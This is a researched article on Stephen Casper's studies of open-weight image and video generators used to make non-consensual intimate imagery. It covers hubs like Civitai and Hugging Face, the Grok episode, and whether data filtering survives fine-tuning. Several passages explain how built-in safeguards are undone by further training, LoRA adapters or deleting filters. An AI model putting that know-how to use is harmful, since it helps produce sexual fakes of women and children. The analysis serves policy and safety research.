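# Stephen Casper on open-weight image and video models and non-consensual deepfakes

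## Open-weight image generators and Casper's work on them

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist by training, is on the public policy faculty of the Harvard Kennedy School. Since 2022 he has studied how people use AI image and video generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. He argues that the companies that publish the underlying models, and the websites that host altered versions, share responsibility with the people who make the pictures. His argument is mainly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

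Researchers call the resulting material non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images or video of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The term also covers leaked private photographs, but Casper writes about imagery made with AI. If the person shown is a minor, the material is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Full nudity is not required. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) count edits that remove a woman's hijab as NCII.

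Most of the people shown are women and girls. Qiwei and colleagues distinguish the harm of deceiving viewers from the harm to the person depicted. A label reading "made with AI" can keep viewers from being deceived, but it doesn't give the woman in the picture back control over how others see her. Prominent forums that trade in NCII already label it as fake. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew (2022), in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, describe a journalist whose likeness appeared in a fake sex video. She received death threats, someone published her home address beside false advertisements offering her for sex, and she stopped writing for months. Such images are often made to humiliate. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), which analyzed requests for them and the surrounding discussions, attributed the activity more to control and power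 than to sexual gratification.

Reliable counts are scarce, since much of the material circulates in private. One of the better recent figures concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of an undressed woman, and over the following week users asked Grok for 4.4 million images, up from about 311,000 the week before. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Qiwei and colleagues cite, estimated that more than 3 million were sexualized and that at least 23,000 showed children. "Sexualized" is a looser category than NCII. Grok is also a closed model that runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can change what it will do for everyone at once, which is impossible with a model whose weights are public.

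### What a download allows

An image generator is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model can turn a written description into a matching picture. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore check each request before running the model, check the picture before sending it, keep a log and ban users.

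Anyone who downloads the weights takes over all of those decisions. The model runs on a private computer, with no log and no connection to the developer. The user can delete any filter that the developer supplied as a separate program. The user can also train the model further, which may restore abilities that the developer tried to remove, and can share the altered copy. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, Casper (2025) stressed that copies spread quickly and no one can recall them. He also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, which has found that offenders prefer open models because they work offline and leave few chances for detection.

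In the same talk, Casper praised open weights for spreading power more widely and making independent safety research possible, and he does not conclude that they are a mistake.

### The two releases of 2022

Casper usually illustrates the difference with two image generators that appeared four months apart. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It could produce near-photographic pictures from a sentence, far more reliably than anything before it, and OpenAI did not release the weights. The company filtered sexual content out of the training data and had outsiders try to break the system before release. It blocked prompts that contained explicit words or famous names, screened the finished images, and suspended users who kept trying.

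Researchers later found ways around these defenses to get some NSFW content (sexual or nude content of any kind, consensual or not) out of DALL-E 2. But in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the model to make NCII of particular people at scale. They relied on what was visible in online communities and published research, so they would have missed abuse that stayed private. Still, communities built around other generators were easy to find.

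Stable Diffusion, developed by the start-up Stability AI, came out in August 2022. DALL-E 2 was one of its main inspirations, and the two models were close in quality. Stability AI planned to give the weights to approved applicants through the website Hugging Face on August 22, but someone leaked them a few days earlier. By September, anyone could use the model on Hugging Face without signing up.

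Stability AI's safeguards were a license, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked NSFW images. The license was nearly unenforceable once people had downloaded the model, and the classifier was an add-on that users could switch off. The company also did little to limit what the model learned. It trained the first version on LAION-5B, a lightly curated collection of web images that included a good deal of pornography and, as a researcher showed in 2023, some CSAM.

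In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Casper praised OpenAI's work on DALL-E 2 without reservation, then added that it was awesome "until it didn't matter at all anymore." Comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion cannot show how much of the later abuse came from open release and how much from training data, because Stable Diffusion was open and was also trained partly on pornography. Stability AI's next version, which it trained on filtered data, helps to separate the two causes. Grok further complicates the comparison, because the owner of a closed model has the means to prevent abuse but may not use them.

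### From celebrities to anyone

Fakes of this kind existed before 2022, but they took skill, time or a large stock of pictures of the victim. Stable Diffusion was also misused mostly against celebrities at first. Cheap further training then widened the range of victims.

A fine-tune is a version of a model that someone has trained further on a small set of examples, such as pictures in one artist's style or of one person. Ordinary fine-tuning rewrites the whole model file. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and stores only a correction to them. Weights sit in large tables, and a full correction to a table of 1,000 rows by 1,000 columns would take a million numbers. LoRA instead computes the correction by multiplying two thin tables, for instance 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which hold 16,000 numbers between them. The resulting file is small and easy to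 share, and making it takes little computing power. When loaded alongside the original model, it steers the output toward a drawing style, a type of scene or a face.

In September 2022, weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, a new fine-tuning technique reduced the number of pictures needed to capture a particular person's likeness to between three and five. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that almost anyone could now become a target, since a few social media posts, yearbook portraits or family snapshots were enough. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) report finding over 34,000 downloadable model variants meant to depict identifiable people. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they put the requirement at about 20 images, which is still fewer than many people have online.

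The same summary reports that 96 percent of the variants depicted women, from world-famous performers to social media users with modest followings. If anything, the published variants understate the technique's reach, because someone who fine-tunes a model on a classmate has little reason to publish the file. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, estimated that threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023, though the scale is unclear without a starting count.

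With nudify apps, consumer services that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, users soon no longer needed to train anything. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates this change to 2023, when an internet connection and one photograph became enough.

### The supply chain

These apps come near the end of a chain that Kamachee and colleagues diagrammed for video generators. The first version of Stable Diffusion, though an image generator, shows how the steps in that chain connect.

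Stability AI, the developer, trained the model and published the weights. Hugging Face, a model hub (a site where people share models and fine-tunes), made them available to the public. Some modifiers then trained the model further on NSFW content, and others wrote interfaces that required no programming. Many uploaded their versions to a hub, most prominently Civitai, where others could build on them. This loop is important in the diagram because a model may go through several rounds of changes by people who have never met, each making it somewhat better at a task the developer never advertised.

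An app operator takes one of these versions and puts it behind a simple website or phone app. In a WIRED interview excerpted by MIT News' *In the Media*, Casper said that the ecosystem "is built on the back of open-source models" and that an app is often little more than such a model with a service around it. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, counted nearly 200 programs that let people without technical skills make NCII within minutes. The user uploads a photograph and may never learn which model altered it. The research firm Graphika found that 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

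Not every case involves all five links. A user with some technical skill can take a model straight from a hub. A hub can also do the work of an app, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, a feature that lets people use models from a web browser. The watchdog AI Forensics gave a picture of a clothed woman to nine of the top-ranked Spaces for editing images, and seven undressed her on request. WIRED reported the finding, and the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress raised it with Hugging Face in a letter published in July. App stores can also limit access. ISD could easily find nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer turned them up.

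Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hubs the "critical bottlenecks" of the chain because there are few of them, but many modifiers, apps and users. Most of Casper's proposals target developers and hubs.

### Casper's career and his texts on the subject

Casper came to AI safety in 2018, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He completed his doctorate in computer science at MIT in 2026, in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's research group. His thesis was about tampering, in which an evaluator alters a model's weights or internal states to check whether harmful behavior comes back. This is a realistic test for an open-weight model, since any user can do the same. By April 2025, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), he was also a research resident at the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and had contributed to the International AI Safety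 Report, an expert review of what is known about AI risks. According to his Harvard Kennedy School biography, he has never worked for big tech and never will. He also advocates heavier regulation, taxes and legal liability for AI companies.

Casper first wrote about deepfakes in the fall of 2022, before Stability AI replaced the first Stable Diffusion. His essay with Phillip Christoffersen and Rui-Jie Yew assigned part of the blame to OpenAI as well as to Stability AI. They posted a long version on the Effective Altruism Forum and a shorter one on the Alignment Forum. The main research paper, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, came out on November 26, 2025. Max Kamachee and Casper led it jointly, with Michelle Ding, Yew, Anka Reuel, Stella Biderman and Hadfield-Menell. Casper gave the FAR.AI talk four days later, and a January 2026 revision of the paper added the Grok episode. The Berkman Klein Center's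 *Stephen Casper* also lists a May 2026 piece on how to evaluate open-weight models, which he and several co-authors published with the research institute RAND.

Casper has explained why he works on deepfakes despite worrying about much larger dangers. He told Shapira that he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, and that deepfakes are not a threat on that scale. But in the FAR.AI talk he described NCII, including imagery of children, as one of the first areas where AI is having "truly widespread and truly devastating impacts."

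The evidence for "widespread" is strongest for material involving children, though even that evidence has limits. Reports involving generative AI to the CyberTipline, the main US channel for reporting child exploitation, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but that total includes grooming guides and other material besides images. Casper also told Shapira that "video deepfake content" had risen by some 26,000 percent between 2024 and 2025. That figure comes from the Internet Watch Foundation and covers only the photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse that the foundation discovered. Growth on that scale implies that it had found very few the year before.

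His other reason is that the case may predict how later AI failures will happen. In the Shapira interview, he called the Grok episode completely foreseeable and fixable, and said he expects most serious AI failures to resemble it, with someone neglecting known precautions or intending harm. He concluded from DALL-E 2 that one careful company cannot make a technology safe once others can copy it. Shapira objected that such lessons assume time to correct mistakes, which a superintelligent system might not allow. Casper acknowledged that he expects a more forgiving world than Shapira does. His emphasis has shifted since 2022, when he and his co-authors urged researchers to hold back from building such image generators. He still favors slowing AI development, but he now thinks planners should assume that a dangerous capability will eventually exist and try to make incidents rarer and easier to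 survive.

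## Which models and hubs the abuse depends on

Casper's proposals depend on people who make NCII having few good models to choose from. If they had hundreds of equally good ones, persuading a few developers to act differently would achieve little. Kamachee and colleagues argue that sexual AI video comes disproportionately from a few open-weight models, above all Wan 2.x from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that altered versions spread mostly through a few hubs, above all Civitai. In the fall of 2025 they tested the claim about models by counting search results.

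### Counting video models

They first searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. This gave them ten model families, each made up of one developer's named model and everything derived from it. They then looked for each family in three places. The first was six Reddit forums, three for sexual content and three for AI art in general. The second combined the models on Civitai with those on a separate site that archives Civitai's models to keep them out of moderators' reach. The third was the videos posted on Civitai.

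For each place, they divided a family's share of the NSFW results by its share of all other results. A ratio above 1 means that the family is more prominent in NSFW content than elsewhere. On Reddit, Wan 2.x had 40.08 percent of the NSFW results and 15.79 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.54. Among videos on Civitai, Wan's ratio was only 1.04 because it dominated both groups, with 94.08 percent of the NSFW results and 90.62 percent of the others.

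The shares matter more than the ratios for the bottleneck claim. If one family accounts for 94 percent of NSFW videos, its developer had a lot of influence over them, whatever else people make with the model. The ratio matters more for assigning blame, since a high one suggests that something about the model, such as weak safeguards, attracts people who want sexual content. The shares show concentration, with Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounting for 86 percent of the NSFW results on Reddit, and Wan alone for 62 percent of the NSFW models on Civitai and the archive.

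The ratios are less consistent. Kamachee and colleagues describe four families as disproportionately used for NSFW content. The table gives their ratios, with a simple average added.

| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and archive | Videos on Civitai | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data | 1.40 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
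| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The description fits Wan, which exceeds 1 on all three measures. It is hard to defend for HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, which each exceed 1 on only one measure and average below 1. LTX-Video's high score also comes from small shares (5.85 percent of NSFW models against 2.51 percent of the others), and it barely appeared in the sexual forums on Reddit.

### How well search results measure abuse

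The researchers counted NSFW content because looking for NCII itself would have raised legal and ethical problems. They assume that models popular for making NSFW content are also popular for making NCII. This is plausible, since both require a model that can render nudity. But someone making a fake of a classmate also needs a faithful likeness, which fictional pornography doesn't require, so people making the two kinds of content may prefer different tools.

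Much NSFW content also doesn't involve real people. Kamachee and colleagues note that some of it is cartoon or anime art, though they saw no sign that any of the ten families specialized in it. They calculated the number of NSFW models by subtracting the number of search results with Civitai's filter on from the number with it off. That count may include models that are violent but not sexual, because Civitai puts graphic violence in the same category as partial nudity, according to the rating scale reproduced in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

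Search results are also a rough measure of use. A post that nobody read counts as much as one that thousands copied, and some model names are ordinary words, so searches can return unrelated results. Mochi, for example, is also a Japanese rice cake. The Mochi family had 13.6 percent of the non-NSFW models on Civitai and the archive but only 0.7 percent of the NSFW ones, and stray matches may explain part of that gap. The researchers examined more than 50 websites, apps and chat servers and kept the few that allowed counting, so private groups are missing. Their percentages also cover only the ten families and leave out videos made by animating an image generator's output, which the researchers say account for a substantial fraction of AI video online.

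In January 2026 the same researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for code words for NCII and CSAM to estimate how much the hubs would have to moderate. They found over 26,000 models, but note that such a word in a model's name is not a clear sign of what the model is for. The search covered only NSFW generators on Civitai but all image and video generators on Hugging Face. The figure roughly indicates how many files a moderator might want to check, and it misses any file with a neutral name.

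### Civitai before its ban on real people

Researchers have measured Civitai more thoroughly than any other hub. The company says its users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters on the site in 2024, and Ghosh and colleagues put its registered users at about 3 million by November of that year. Three independent studies cover roughly the same period without relying on Casper's counts.

The 34,000 variants in *Deepfakes on Demand* all came from Civitai, where uploaders had tagged them as depicting real people. By the end of 2024, users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. About 2,800 accounts uploaded the variants. Almost half of these accounts uploaded only one, but a single account uploaded 975. This somewhat weakens the idea that modifiers are too numerous to target, and Hawkins and his co-authors suggest that banning the most active uploaders could slow their spread.

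They could not show how many of these variants people used for NCII, because they generated no images. Fewer than 130 were explicitly tagged for nudity or NSFW use, while about 5,000 had a milder suggestive tag. Uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on the site but not models that could produce them. An uploader could stay within the rules by choosing harmless sample images.

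For a second test, Hawkins and his co-authors hand-labeled 15,349 fairly popular variants of two image-model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Civitai was by far the more important hub, with 1,884 variants for depicting identifiable people, compared with 197 on Hugging Face. Flux accounted for 61 percent of the total only five months after the German start-up Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024. A new model can evidently take over quickly, so the video counts from the fall of 2025 cannot establish which open models lead in late 2026.

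*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025; published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026) found nearly the same number using a different method. Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 40.6 million images and 231,252 models that users had posted on Civitai by the end of 2024. Of the adapters, 33,804, or about 15 percent, were marked as depicting real people. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to help identify the subjects from the file names, then discarded doubtful cases, which left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the most common group. The method could recognize only people with a public record, so it would have missed private individuals.

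They also found that the NSFW share of newly posted images rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. They seem to count everything above the mildest rating, including revealing clothes, so this doesn't mean that 80 percent of the images were pornographic. A smaller finding is more useful for the bottleneck claim. Most of the ten most popular standalone models on Civitai were derivatives of two Stability AI models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. When Wagner and Cetinic prompted these ten models with only the word "woman," most of the results were nude, whereas "man" tended to produce men in professional clothes. Both original models showed weaker gender biases. The modifiers relied on a few developers for the original models, then pushed those models further toward sexual content.

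Ghosh and colleagues studied demand through a Civitai feature that let users offer payment for a model or picture they wanted. Of 4,847 requests between October 2023 and January 2025, 43 percent had at least one sample image that Civitai rated as NSFW. A human reviewer confirmed that 323 requests, about 7 percent, asked for depictions of real people, disproportionately female celebrities. Only 24 of those came with NSFW samples, but as with the uploads, the site's rules gave people a reason to hide a sexual purpose, so the number of requests that had one is probably higher. Most requests were for tools rather than finished pictures, so one paid request could supply many later users.

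Civitai did better at keeping out models for making sexual imagery of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for CSAM and removing another five to ten models a month, and Hawkins and his co-authors found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic minors. Hubs can evidently enforce a rule when they look for violations themselves, as Casper and his co-authors ask them to.

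### The move to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the ban would remove every variant in the Hawkins study. Wagner and Cetinic observe that Civitai presented the decision mainly as regulatory compliance and said little about the ethics. Payment processors are not part of the supply chain Casper describes, yet they seem to have brought about a ban that years of criticism had not.

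Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and users organized to save copies. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that hundreds of people in a chat group were moving many of these models to Hugging Face. They gave the models bland names that hid their purpose and kept an index elsewhere. The reporter found the models with the help of a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded at least 50,000 deletions.

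Those figures imply roughly a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within about two months. Anyone who had downloaded one of the others could still use or share it, and some may have been reposted in places nobody checked. But most of the collection was no longer on a large public hub where a newcomer could browse it. The move fits an older pattern. Kamachee and colleagues note that many early tools for making NCII were on GitHub, a site for sharing software, before distribution shifted to Civitai and Hugging Face. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes forum users exchanging resources and strategies across several platforms. Hubs may be bottlenecks at any given time, but a ban at one hub is less effective if people can move to a less strict one.

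Hugging Face's rules could be read as either allowing or banning the re-uploads. The company prohibited sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban in the policy on models of real people, which can have innocent uses such as satire. Hawkins and his co-authors quoted another clause that prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, and concluded that all such models probably violated it.

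Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media, but it did reply to the AI policy publication Transformer, which reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face hosted models for making sexual images of celebrities, including some who had become famous as teenagers. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company's head of communications said its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report what they found. She did not say whether the company searched for such models itself. Hugging Face then took down some, but not all, of the models Transformer had reported. Kamachee and colleagues write that some models of real people stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests.

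A year later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of politicians and other public figures. Most of the users from the earlier investigation still had accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. The company did not comment. The chip maker Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) raises similar doubts about how the site applies its policy to language models without safety training.

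### Who uses Hugging Face's image editors

Hugging Face offers models to download, but it also runs Spaces on its own site, where it has much the same opportunity to block a request as the owner of a closed model. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the AI Forensics report that found seven of nine image editors undressed a woman on request, examined how often anyone blocked requests in Spaces.

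They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task and used a language model to review the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent checked the output for explicit content, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. They tested the nine editors with an AI-generated photograph and one plainly worded request, and did not try to get around a filter. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

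Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up their own image editors on Hugging Face, with nothing to suggest sexual use, and recorded what people asked for over a week. Users received an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73 percent were sexual. Of those, 83 percent, or about 60 percent of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture. That person was a woman in 95 percent of these cases. About 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.

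This is the best evidence so far of what people want from such tools, because it records requests rather than file names. But the researchers kept no information about users, so they cannot tell whether the requests came from 1,000 people or 100 persistent ones. They call 73 percent a lower bound because they had not advertised the editors as NSFW. However, a person who gets an error message may reword the request, and if people did this more often with sexual requests, the percentage would be too high. A language model did the classifying, and humans checked only part of the sample. Some of the uploaded pictures may also have shown people who do not exist.

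Only 3.6 percent of the requests concerned a recognizable person, while nearly all the models of real people on Civitai depicted someone with at least a small public following. Counts of public model files, including Casper's, therefore provide little information about private individuals, who may now be the more common targets.

In an update on August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce NCII. It argued that Hugging Face could adopt such a system. By then Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, had asked the company what review it did before a Space became public.

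### The case of Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, X users could misuse Grok without a hub or a fine-tune by asking for what they wanted in ordinary posts. Kamachee and colleagues had looked at Grok in November 2025, before the scandal, because xAI, unlike most owners of closed video generators, deliberately allowed NSFW output. Grok accounted for 12.7 percent of the NSFW results in their Reddit sample. They gave it an NSFW ratio of 0.58, well below Wan's 1.39 and Stable Video Diffusion's 1.04, which seemed to support their focus on open weights.

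These ratios are on a different scale from those in the main results, where Wan scores 2.54 and Stable Video Diffusion 1.90. For both models, the main score is about 1.83 times the ratio here, so the lower figures are probably counts of NSFW results divided by counts of other results, without the conversion into market shares. Multiplying Grok's 0.58 by the same factor gives 1.06, which would put it behind Wan and Stable Video Diffusion but ahead of the eight other open families. The Reddit data therefore contained some warning about Grok a month before the scandal.

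The January 2026 revision of the paper acknowledges the misuse of Grok. At the peak of that misuse, an independent researcher counted 7,751 sexualized images from Grok in one hour. Kamachee and colleagues concede that closed models, too, "can face severe misuse when safety controls are insufficient." Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that most of those attacks were linked to Grok.

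Grok posted its pictures on a public network, where researchers could count them, but the output of an open model usually stays on a private computer until someone shares it. Download counts don't measure that output, because a model downloaded once can produce any number of pictures or none. This evidence therefore doesn't prove that closed models now cause more harm than open ones.

The Grok case rules out a simple version of Casper's claim, that large-scale abuse depends on open release. It strengthens a broader version, that the choices of a few companies largely determine how easy the abuse is, since here a single company made the choices. Open weights still make the abuse harder to limit once it has started. After the backlash, X restricted some of the images, although NBC News reported that Grok would still make them. Alibaba could not place even partial restrictions on the copies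 of Wan that people have already downloaded.

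## Whether safeguards help once the weights are public

When Alibaba published Wan's weights, it gave up every control over the model except the safeguards built into them, and users can undo those too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous."

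Casper's case therefore depends on friction, meaning effort, cost or delay that makes misuse rarer without making it impossible. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) give a formula for measuring friction in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. A person who wants a forbidden picture needs a total time of t₁ + t₂ × Q, where t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, t₂ is the time it takes to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of tries needed for a good chance of success. The owner of a closed model can make Q very large, but users who can alter an open model can bring Q back down, so its developer has to make t₁ large. Creţu and her co-authors would call an open model secure only if altering it took about as much effort as training a new one, though Casper would accept much less.

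The formula describes one person working alone. But with open models, one person can spend t₁ altering the model and post the result on a hub, and everyone who downloads it skips that step. A safeguard in the weights therefore slows most users only if few people remove it or if hubs take down the altered copies.

### What Casper asks of developers

Kamachee and colleagues recommend four measures, including data filtering and unlearning. In data filtering, a developer removes a kind of content from the data before training so that the model does not learn to produce it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability the model already has.

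The developer should also run tampering tests of the kind Casper studied in his thesis, which involve fine-tuning a copy of the model for harmful use to see how quickly the ability comes back. Casper and his co-authors knew of only one leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss.

Finally, the developer can release the model in stages. It might first run the model on its own computers, then let users fine-tune it there, then publish some of the layers, and only then publish the rest. Before the full release, the developer can watch what people try to do and improve the safeguards. However, staging makes misuse no harder once everything is published, and publishing only some layers has technical problems. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Also, most image generators are diffusion models, which build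 a picture over many rounds of refinement, and every round would require communication between the user's computer and the developer's.

A detachable filter, like the one that came with the first Stable Diffusion, is not among the four measures, because deleting it adds almost nothing to t₁. Casper and colleagues think such filters are worth supplying but leave them out of their research agenda for open-weight models.

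### Stable Diffusion 2

Casper's main real-world evidence for data filtering is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022 after using an automatic filter to remove adult images from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who complained that the new version was useless for NSFW content, and they checked this complaint on Civitai. Searches for three explicit terms returned at least 179,345 images for the 1.x versions and 128 for the 2.x versions, a ratio of about 1,400 to 1. The true ratio is probably higher, because Civitai stopped counting results for one search at 100,000.

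They also counted the NSFW models built on each version and reported the ratio of these to ordinary models, so readers can work out how many ordinary models people built.

| Models on Civitai | 1.x | 2.x | 1.x divided by 2.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| NSFW models per other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| Other models (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | 81 |

The 199-fold gap is the product of the two numbers below it. Most of it exists because hardly anyone built anything on 2.x, including models for drawing styles and landscapes. Only the factor of about 2.5 is specific to NSFW content. About a third of the 1.x models were NSFW, compared with a sixth of the 2.x models, which is a real difference but far smaller than 199-fold. We can't make the same correction for images because the researchers didn't count the ordinary ones. If those also differed 81-fold,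 the gap of 1,400 would shrink to about 17.

People had several reasons to avoid the new version. Fortune (2022) reported that celebrities had become harder to generate, along with NSFW content. Stability AI had also replaced OpenAI's text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, the company's head, Emad Mostaque, said that OpenAI's encoder recognized many celebrities and artists and the new one did not. Users also had to learn to write prompts differently. Even without a nudity filter, the loss of celebrities would have made 2.0 worse for producing NCII of famous people.

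The 2.x figures also combine versions with different filters. Stability AI announced "less restrictive dataset filtering" in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), weeks after 2.0 came out. Creţu and colleagues cite later research that still got sexually explicit images from 2.x models.

The filter may also have caused part of the general decline, since modifiers tend to work where others already do. In that case, 2.5 understates the filter's effect. But even then, the counts show only that people who wanted NSFW content did not choose the filtered model. They could keep using 1.x, so the counts cannot show that filtering reduced the total amount of NSFW content, let alone NCII. A better test would have been to filter the first version, when users had no older model of similar quality to return to.

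### Wan's reported filtering

Wan complicates the argument because it became the leading open model for NSFW video even though Alibaba wrote in its Wan 2.1 technical report that it had scored all the training data for NSFW content and filtered out what was inappropriate. Alibaba did not give the threshold it used or the amount it removed. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the filter was weak, and Alibaba did not answer their questions.

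Alternatively, the filter may have worked reasonably well, and LoRA adapters may have restored the ability it removed. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that make video models better at NSFW content. Alibaba could have used a stricter filter if the original was weak, but if adapters restored the ability, a stricter filter might have delayed its return only briefly. Testing Wan without any adapters would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers only counted search results.

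Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Wan may have fared differently because of the available alternatives. People unhappy with 2.0 could use a model they already knew, while Wan was perhaps good enough to be worth modifying. If so, filtering works best when the filtered model isn't much better than its unfiltered rivals, but ambitious developers hope to build models that are.

### Experiments on data filtering

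The most encouraging experiment was on language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A list of keywords flagged documents, and in one version a small classifier then rechecked some of them. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The models trained on filtered data scored much lower on tests of the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

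The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates to their weights and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after the original training could withstand. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone pasted into the prompt, and no defense held when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

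O'Brien and his co-authors admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run more, and their own attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They think finding good training material may be the real obstacle. The material they used for the attack, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to get.

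That obstacle largely disappears with sexual images. Pornography is plentiful and free, and collecting it takes no expertise. The user can also see at once whether a picture is convincing, while a novice can't easily tell whether a model's answer about a virus is right. The likeness in NCII comes from photographs the user supplies, so the developer can't filter it out.

O'Brien and his co-authors also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Nudity fits neither category well, because a model learns to depict it, but this is much simpler than learning virology.

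Creţu and her co-authors tested filtering on image generators. They studied removing children from the training data, which child-safety organizations recommend for datasets that include adult sexual content. Removing only CSAM is not enough, because a model can combine things it has only seen separately. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors found 94 percent of the images of children in one dataset, but it also flagged 35 percent of the images without children. In a dataset of billions of images, it would miss millions of children.

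Since nobody can lawfully test for CSAM, the researchers tested a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. They trained small generators with and without the filter and asked people to judge the results. The filtered models needed at most 12 prompts for a 95 percent chance of producing at least one image of a child wearing glasses, or a success rate of roughly 23 percent per prompt. The filter did have some effect, since the children in these images looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. But after brief fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more prompt than the unfiltered ones.

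A better detector would not have solved the problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after an early version of Stable Diffusion was trained. No prompt produced the character, but after they fine-tuned the model, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models."

Their conclusion depends partly on the standard they apply. They consider determined offenders who already break the law and will put up with delays, whereas Casper also wants to discourage people who would give up easily. Their experiments also differ from his proposal, since they removed children rather than nudity, and a pair of glasses may be easier to add than a realistic body. Still, their work addresses the question more directly than anything in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. Kamachee and colleagues cite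 *Deep Ignorance* and the paper on GLIDE, an earlier image generator, to support the claim that NSFW filtering substantially raises the barriers to misuse. One version of GLIDE was trained without pictures of people. According to Creţu and colleagues, its developers couldn't prompt it to produce people, but a generator that cannot depict anyone is far less useful than any current product.

Even narrower filtering has a price. Some of the models trained without children also had trouble with playgrounds, or drew mothers as older women.

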